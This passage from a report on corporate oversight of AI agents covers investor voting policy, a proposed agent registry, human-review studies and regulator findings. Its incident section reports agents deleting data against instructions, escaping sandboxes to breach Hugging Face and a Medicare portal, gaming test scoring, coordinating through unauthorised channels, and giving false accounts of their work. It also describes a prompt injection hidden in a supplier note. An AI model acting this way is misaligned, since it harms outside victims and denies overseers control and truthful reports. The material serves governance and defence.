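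Most companies therefore get their outside checks from other sources. Banks have supervisors, and EU companies that use high-risk AI will have duties under the AI Act. Other companies may have only the assurance they choose to buy and any pressure from their shareholders.

Glass Lewis advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. Under its 2026 US voting guidelines, it will not normally oppose directors over AI oversight unless poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. If so, it looks at which directors or committee were responsible, and may recommend voting against them if their oversight, response or disclosure was inadequate. This applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and does not require proof of bad faith.

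The policy has limits. It applies mainly after the damage is done, investors can ignore the advice, and they have little to judge if a company discloses little about its agents. No director is widely known to have lost a seat because of it. Investors have shown some interest in AI oversight, however. In February 2024, before Glass Lewis adopted the policy, about 37% of votes at Apple supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal failed, but a board can't easily dismiss a vote of that size. Glass Lewis has also said that it will stop offering a single standard set of recommendations from 2027, so its view of AI oversight may soon carry less weight.

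The register that Blycha and colleagues propose would apply more directly to companies that use agents. An insurer, for example, would enter its claims agent in an independent legal registry, linking it to the insurer as the legal person responsible for it. The entry would include a machine-readable legal document setting out what the agent may do and which laws apply. When the agent tried to act, software would check the action against that document. The insurer could revoke the agent's authority through what the proposal calls a "legal kill switch".

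This goes further than the identities and owners in Singapore's framework, because people outside the insurer could find out who was responsible for the agent. Other companies could also refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If the insurer's agent tried to order repairs from a building firm, the firm could first confirm that a real insurer had authorised it. Staff who had set up an agent without approval would find it harder to use with outsiders, and a refusal might be how management first learned that the agent existed.

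The proposal dates from November 2026 and is not law. Blycha and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including drafting, participants who stay outside the system and a lack of empirical validation. A government would also have to decide who runs the register and how far to require its use. Some legal rules would be easy to check automatically, such as a limit on the size of a repair order. Others depend on judgement, and a company's lawyers may disagree about whether a claim was handled "fairly" even with the whole file. A registered agent could stay within every limit in its entry and still reject a valid claim. The customer could use the register to find out whom to hold responsible, but the insurer's board would still have to find out how often the agent rejected valid claims.

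## What agent incidents show about approval and control

Real incidents can help settle whether static oversight frameworks are adequate for AI agents. If a competent reviewer would have found the fault when the company approved the agent, the lack of an ordinary control explains the incident. An incident supports critics of static oversight if the agent or its surroundings changed after approval in a way that no single review could have covered.

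The people or companies involved have described in detail five incidents that happened between July 2025 and July 2026. In two, someone was using an agent for their own work. The other three happened while AI developers were training or testing models with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

### Two agents that deleted data

Replit's customers create software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 one of them, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for people in the software business called SaaStr, was building an application and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

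Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly within days. He said the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

The constraint was only an instruction, with no guardrail to enforce it, and the agent had permission to change live data. Software teams separated test data from live data long before AI agents existed, so a conventional security review should have caught this.

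OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval before deleting any. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. It began deleting emails and did not stop when she messaged it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

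This case gives critics of static oversight more support. Yue had tested the agent and nobody had changed its instructions, but the test did not resemble the conditions she later used it in. Still, an ordinary permission limit that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have saved the emails, even after the agent lost the instruction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do. It had authorised the agents to attack practice software inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. But the agents got onto the internet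 and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

The agents' goal contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. OpenAI's scoring software did not run the check they were trying to pass, so the attack did not improve their scores.

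OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal system as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
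- On 5 July, after that system had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the system, and its cyber security tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

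Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The most revealing was the alert of 27 June, which worked and which responders investigated correctly. At Knight Capital, by contrast, staff had ignored emails that nobody had designed as alerts. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June, but the company says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about it. OpenAI was still reviewing its response when it published its account in August.

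OpenAI also had software that checks a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company used it on many training runs and on most employee use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

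By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests, and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

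A conventional review would have caught part of this. A reviewer could have asked who would notice if the sandbox failed, and learned that the reasoning monitors were not running. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws, which no reviewer could have listed. The crash of 5 July was also an obvious reason to reassess. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later, although its leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing.

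### The Medicare statistics portal

In a separate incident, someone asked an OpenAI agent to research medical spending, which sounds like routine office work. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, this agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

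Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
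| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review old training and test runs. It then waited about four weeks before emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. When OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, but the Australian government still had not heard about it.

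Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, but had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

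Kwon promised to give immediate notice of future breaches and to increase monitoring during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government has set up a task force and is considering requiring companies to report such incidents.

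An agent that researches medical spending needs some internet access, so a reviewer might reasonably have approved it. Fewer reviewers would have predicted that the agent would attack a website that did not provide the data it requested. But Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a company can check an agent's web requests for signs of an attack without predicting which site it will target. Any competent plan for security incidents names who must tell the victim and how soon, so the late notice had nothing to do with static oversight.

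### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It had been testing models with an outside company, Irregular, in exercises where a model must find hidden information in a practice target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations.

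Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had breached three companies during security tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Six runs involved unauthorised access, four of them to the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The tests took place between April and July, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). If the first breach was in April, it went unnoticed for at least eleven weeks.

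Checking a sample of records, as auditors often do, would have been a poor way to find these breaches. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. An auditor would have had to examine about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance. A technician could have found the cause with much less work by trying to open an outside website from the test environment.

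This incident is the strongest support for the view that existing frameworks are enough. Anthropic believed it had a guardrail that did not exist, and nobody had checked. The fault also lay partly in the arrangement with a supplier, and conventional risk frameworks cover such arrangements at length. British regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer for a similar failure to test a supplier's assurances. According to the OECD's summary, Anthropic temporarily halted AI training, strengthened its security and reorganised some of its work.

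### Which controls failed

| Incident | What failed | What a good conventional review could have found | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Constraint, guardrail, permission | The agent could change live data | Very little |
| OpenClaw | Constraint, guardrail, permission | The agent could delete emails without approval | The loss of an instruction in a large inbox |
| Hugging Face | Goal, guardrail, monitoring, escalation | No reasoning monitors on the tests, unclear rules for stopping a run | Unknown software flaws, cooperation between agents |
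| Medicare | Guardrail, monitoring, escalation | No effective check on web requests, no prompt notice to victims | An attack during routine research |
| Anthropic | Guardrail, monitoring | The open internet connection | Very little |

Ordinary controls would have prevented or shortened all five incidents, which supports the view that existing frameworks are enough if companies apply them properly. Governance Intelligence quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, making a similar point about the Hugging Face incident. He argues that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that calling the AI "rogue" distracts from it. A board can ask who made that decision and what replaced the safeguards.

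However, most of the controls missing in the three developers' cases have to work continuously. Even if OpenAI had reviewed its sandbox perfectly in April and planned to review it again a year later, agents would still have found new flaws in June and July. The model responsible for most of the attack was still in training in May and June, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs behind that model. A sandbox that had been adequate for earlier models could therefore become inadequate without anyone changing it.

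OpenAI accepts in its technical report that testing security once is not enough, because systems change quickly and small changes can combine to create a gap. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the incident believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers will also have to train models to stop when a task is impossible, which an ordinary company that buys an agent cannot do itself.

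The incidents are therefore good evidence against approving an agent and then leaving it alone, but much weaker evidence against existing risk frameworks as a whole. Good frameworks include monitoring, incident response and testing after changes, and OpenAI had versions of all three. Its worst mistakes were failing to extend the monitoring to these tests and continuing after people had seen the warnings.

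### Limits of the evidence

Five cases are too few to show how often agents fail or which cause is most common. They also come from unusual settings, and in the three developers' cases the models ran without safeguards that customers would normally have. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. This is the company's own figure for one test, but it suggests that the break-ins are a poor guide to how a customer's agent will behave.

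Most of the facts come from the organisations responsible. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their staff worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. But OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the decision of 27 June to let the run continue. A director would most want an independent examination of these earlier events, but only OpenAI's own account covers them.

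METR has since called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to interview staff, read complete records of what the agents did and run the models themselves. A board that wanted to know why a warning went no further might need less access, since it could learn that from interviews and internal messages without studying the model.

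The way incidents are discovered also distorts the sample. Hugging Face caught an intruder, Lemkin and Yue saw their data disappear, and Anthropic and OpenAI found old breaches when they searched for them. A developer that never searched would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer. The sample also contains no gradual, hard-to-notice failures, such as a run of wrongly rejected insurance claims, which may matter more to most companies than the sandbox incidents.

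### What the boards did

More is known about OpenAI's board than about the others. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The committee oversees safety across OpenAI, including its commercial business, and can halt a model's release. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure.

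A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it. A board committee that reviews AI systems only before launch would not review such a model either. It would need separate rules on which tests are dangerous enough to require approval and which incidents during testing it must hear about.

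OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). According to the technical report, response teams reported regularly to executives, and the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance, which includes the committee. OpenAI does not give the date the committee first heard about the agents or describe any questions it asked. The leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board, so the directors probably did not either.

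The early warnings would not count as red flags in a Caremark claim if they never reached the directors. The directors' position changed once the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee learned about Medicare in August. If it did, it should have asked why nobody had told Australia. If it did not, the reporting system had failed again within weeks of a major incident.

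Paul Christiano, a technical expert who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined the committee and the foundation's board, the OpenAI Foundation announced. His appointment should make it harder for management to give the committee a vague answer about how a model behaves, but it does not ensure that warnings reach the committee.

Other changes may reduce the information available to directors. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another AI-generated summary. Around the start of October, OpenAI also dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

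The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied wrongdoing and said that current employees were afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

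The committee could check both accounts by interviewing the three former employees without management present and asking METR whether its access has changed.

Less is publicly known about what the boards of Anthropic and Replit did. Politicians have so far questioned executives more than directors. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear. The Australian government is also considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safeguards could require the company to hand over internal documents, which might show when its directors first heard about the agents.

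## What reviewers and boards can see of an agent's work

Existing frameworks, agent-specific frameworks and outside audits all depend on someone noticing when an agent does something wrong. That person might be a claims handler who approves the agent's decisions, an engineer who reads its logs or a director who reads a quarterly paper. Researchers have often tested people who check individual AI outputs, but most of the evidence about directors comes from a regulator's review and from surveys.

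### How readily people accept wrong answers

People who would have found the right answer alone may abandon it when a computer suggests a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had simulated the product, and a real one that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust.

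Other experiments have found much weaker automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets' training or experience may have protected them, but they were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

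How well people review AI output also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. A claims handler can check a payment amount in seconds, but may need an hour to establish what caused the damage to a roof.

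Some of this research probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Participants in several of the nine came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had no stake in the answers. The other four all tested experts on tasks that matched their own work.

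The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with consultations to those of doctors who did not. The researchers could not tell the two sets of notes apart, so the doctors with the chatbot had probably not copied its assessments. The result does not show that these doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

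### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are safe, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

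Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests for confirmation with an automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People may also approve a harmful action because the request leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the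 request looks wrong.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave groups of 20 different amounts of information. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
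| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped the volunteers a good deal, but the groups were small, so it is uncertain whether arranging the information better also helped. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

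Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete tasks with a coding agent. The researchers warned everyone that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and some of the agent's code contained a fault that these checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

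Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Companies should therefore choose reviewers who know the work itself and give them enough time to check it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a large insurer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is faulty. At two minutes per action, checking them all would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

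The insurer could save money by hurrying its reviewers. It would need only six if they spent 16 seconds on each action, the volunteers' median time with the short description. But volunteers who saw that description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The insurer would need 14 reviewers if they spent 39 seconds on each action, as the volunteers did with a full log. If these 14 made mistakes at the same rate as the volunteers, they would stop about seven of the day's ten faulty actions and wrongly block about 1,250 sound ones. In practice they would probably approve more actions of both kinds, because faults would be much rarer than in the experiment.

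Checking a random 1% of the actions would take one person about three hours and 20 minutes a day. If ten actions a day were faulty, the reviewer would take about ten days on average to find one, and about 100 would have occurred by then. The reviewer would have a 37% chance of finding none in the first ten days, and the insurer would have to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

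A reviewer may not recognise every fault in the actions they check. If s is the share of actions checked and d is the chance of recognising a fault, an average of 1/(s × d) faults occur up to and including the first one discovered. With a 1% sample and a reviewer who recognises 39% of faults, like the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, that is about 250 faults, or roughly 25 days at ten faults a day. This average does not depend on the agent's error rate, because a more accurate agent makes mistakes more slowly but the reviewer also takes longer to find one.

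The insurer can do much better by choosing which actions to check. Suppose the riskiest 500 actions, such as large rejections and changes to customers' bank details, contain six of the ten daily faults. With a reviewer who recognises every fault, the results would be:

| Actions checked each day | Hours needed | Average wait for first fault | Faults by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 333 | Less than a day | 1 |
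| 100 chosen at random from all 10,000 | 3.3 | 10 days | 100 |
| 100 chosen at random from the riskiest 500 | 3.3 | Less than a day | 8 |
| All of the riskiest 500 | 16.7 | Less than a day | 2 |

The reviewer finds the first fault about 12 times sooner by concentrating the same 100 checks on the 500 riskiest actions. But if the insurer misjudged the risk and those 500 actions contained only 5% of the faults, this would work no better than checking at random. Either way, the reviewer would miss every fault outside the group. A reviewer who split the 100 checks equally between the riskiest 500 and the rest would find the first fault in the risky group within about two days, and the first one elsewhere after about 48 days.

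Reviewers could start with the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, the insurer's agent would take about 80 irreversible actions a day, and a person could check them all in advance in two hours and 40 minutes. The insurer's share might be much higher, because nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering. The 0.8% figure may also be inaccurate, because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

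Random checks are still useful for measuring how often an agent goes wrong. Over a 90-day quarter, a 1% sample would contain 9,000 actions. If the reviewer found nine faults, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.05% and 0.19%. That estimate is precise enough for a board paper, but it comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

Software can also choose which actions people check, but then nobody sees the ones it misses. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it passed these to people who approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, the software and the people would stop about 68% of the violations. The researchers also let the software block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. When a rule is clear enough for software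 to enforce, an automatic block may therefore be safer than a request for approval.

### The Australian regulator's letter

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, which together hold A$9.8 trillion. In late 2025 it examined how a selected group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees used AI. On 30 April 2026 it wrote to every company it regulates about its findings.

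APRA (2026) reported that boards were strongly interested in AI's benefits, particularly for productivity and customer experience. Many directors were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management about the risks. Boards also relied too heavily on summaries and vendors' presentations, without properly examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. Directors need other evidence because a vendor wants to sell its product and may know little about the permissions and data a particular company has given the product.

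APRA found that many companies' internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents. Companies relied on samples and on checks at one point in time, which APRA considered "ill suited" to models that change and get worse over time. Few companies monitored continuously, and supplier contracts rarely dealt specifically with model updates. APRA also criticised a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology".

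APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to:

- understand AI well enough to set the company's direction and challenge management effectively;
- oversee an AI strategy that fits the company's risk appetite, with monitoring and reports that cover suppliers and clear triggers for action when AI does not work as expected.

It expects management to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, involve people in high-risk decisions, and monitor AI continuously, with more effort for more critical uses.

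APRA proposed no new rules because its existing standards contain principles that apply to any technology. Most of the companies accepted that these standards covered AI, but few had put them into practice, and another rule might not have led more of them to do so. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey said in the announcement of the letter that APRA was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" but expected significant improvement. APRA also warned that if companies failed to control AI risks, it would supervise them more strictly and take enforcement action where appropriate.

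The letter supports the view that existing duties are broad enough for agents but traditional testing and auditing are not. APRA's remedy was for directors to learn more and for companies to improve their internal checks, and it did not require outside audits of AI. The letter cannot show how common these problems are, because APRA did not say how many companies it had examined or how many boards had each weakness.

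ASIC followed with a letter on 8 May about the cyber threat from advanced AI. ASIC required companies to put the letter before their boards and risk committees, according to Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. In August, APRA and ASIC published a joint paper, and ASIC issued a checklist for boards and executives alongside it. In its corporate plan that month, APRA promised to scrutinise AI governance more closely while keeping the overall regulatory burden roughly level, according to *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026).

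### What surveys of directors have found

Surveys by consultancies suggest that directors outside Australian finance also have gaps in their knowledge of AI. In a McKinsey survey, 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, and nearly one in three said AI was not on the agenda, according to Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026).

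Directors rate their knowledge of AI more highly when they compare themselves with their peers. *Split Decisions* (2026), a BCG survey of 625 chief executives and board members, found that 75% of the board members rated their AI knowledge as equal to or better than their peers'. Nearly 40% of the chief executives said boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. Both can be true, because a director can know as much as other directors and still know too little. Chief executives may also undervalue a board that disagrees with them.

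Boards seem to be spending time on AI. More than 62% of directors in NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) said they set aside time for the full board to discuss it. Protiviti and BoardProspects' *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) gives a much lower figure because it asked whether boards discussed AI at every meeting. They also found that companies whose boards regularly discussed AI earned higher returns from it. These discussions may help, or boards may spend more time on AI when it is already making money.

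These surveys mostly measure how often boards talk about AI, and a board could discuss AI strategy at every meeting without seeing its claims agent's error rate. Investors have started to ask which managers brief the board on AI and how often, according to EY, which spoke in late 2025 with institutional investors managing $55 trillion.

### Reports that AI has summarised

Many directors now use AI to prepare for meetings. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports on a survey of 104 directors of American public companies. It found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. More than half said their company gave them no guidance on using it.

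OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards, reports that 54% of directors who use AI summarise board papers or other documents with it. Most respondents to a Deloitte survey, *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), did not know whether their directors used such tools. Many companies may therefore be unable to tell whether a director has read the papers or only an AI summary of them.

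An accurate summary can still leave out what directors most need to know. Suppose the head of claims uses a language model to condense 400 complaints into one page for the board. Most are about slow replies, so the summary focuses on those. Three customers complain that the agent rejected claims above $20,000 without a person's approval, which the board has forbidden. The summary could omit these three complaints and still describe the 400 fairly.

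A director would struggle to notice the gap. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong AI advice from failing to act because the AI did not prompt it. Directors who read only a summary are especially prone to failing to act, because they do not know what they have missed.

The risk grows when AI summarises information in several stages. An agent's logs might be summarised for the operations team, again for management's paper and a third time for the director. If each summary independently kept 90% of the important warnings, only about 73% would reach the director. Justice Lee's advice that directors still read the papers would protect them from omissions in the third summary but not in the first two.

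The agent's own account may also be false. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected publicly reported incidents of AI systems misleading people. One system gave profit figures for trading strategy tests it had never run. A coding agent said it had saved files when it had not. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users ticket numbers and waiting times for a human review process that did not exist. These cases do not show how often AI systems mislead people, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own report that a person reviewed its work.

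A company can avoid some of these problems by taking important figures from records the agent cannot change. Hossain and colleagues' software, for example, records the actions an agent actually takes, not the agent's description of them. The insurer's claims system could likewise count rejections above $20,000 that lack an approval code, which would reveal the three breaches even if every summary had omitted them. Someone would still need to compare a few summaries with the original documents, because a count covers only the problems the company already knows to look for. Matera's warning signs, such as a number of alerts that never changes, could help show when the filtering itself has failed.

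### Where human oversight works best

People seem to examine an agent's plans more closely than its individual actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they have safety concerns. Still, a plan shows what the agent intends to achieve, and a person can change it before the agent acts. Approving plans is therefore more promising than approving every step, provided that controls keep the agent to the plan.

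People can also watch an agent work and interrupt it. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic did not measure whether this prevented more harm.

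In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort. Oversight was much less effective in *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues. Only 8.6% of its 303 participants noticed that attackers had made an agent act against them. The most effective warnings interrupted people's work and were easy to check.

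Visible failures help people concentrate, at least briefly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed faults when the automatic checks failed. They then fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that one incident will not keep reviewers alert for long.

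The evidence supports using people to approve plans and a limited number of serious actions, investigate alerts, and stop an agent when necessary. These reviewers need time, knowledge of the work and the relevant history. The evidence gives little support for asking one person to approve hundreds of routine actions a day. There is much less direct evidence about boards, because the surveys measure directors' knowledge and habits, not whether better-informed boards prevent more failures.

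A company can measure how well its own reviewers work by adding harmless test requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did. Their approval is a useful control if they reject 18 of 20 test requests, but close to a formality if they reject only three. Telling reviewers how they did may also help. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Directors would learn more from the share of test requests that reviewers rejected than from the number of actions they approved.

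## How directors can question management about goals, constraints and guardrails

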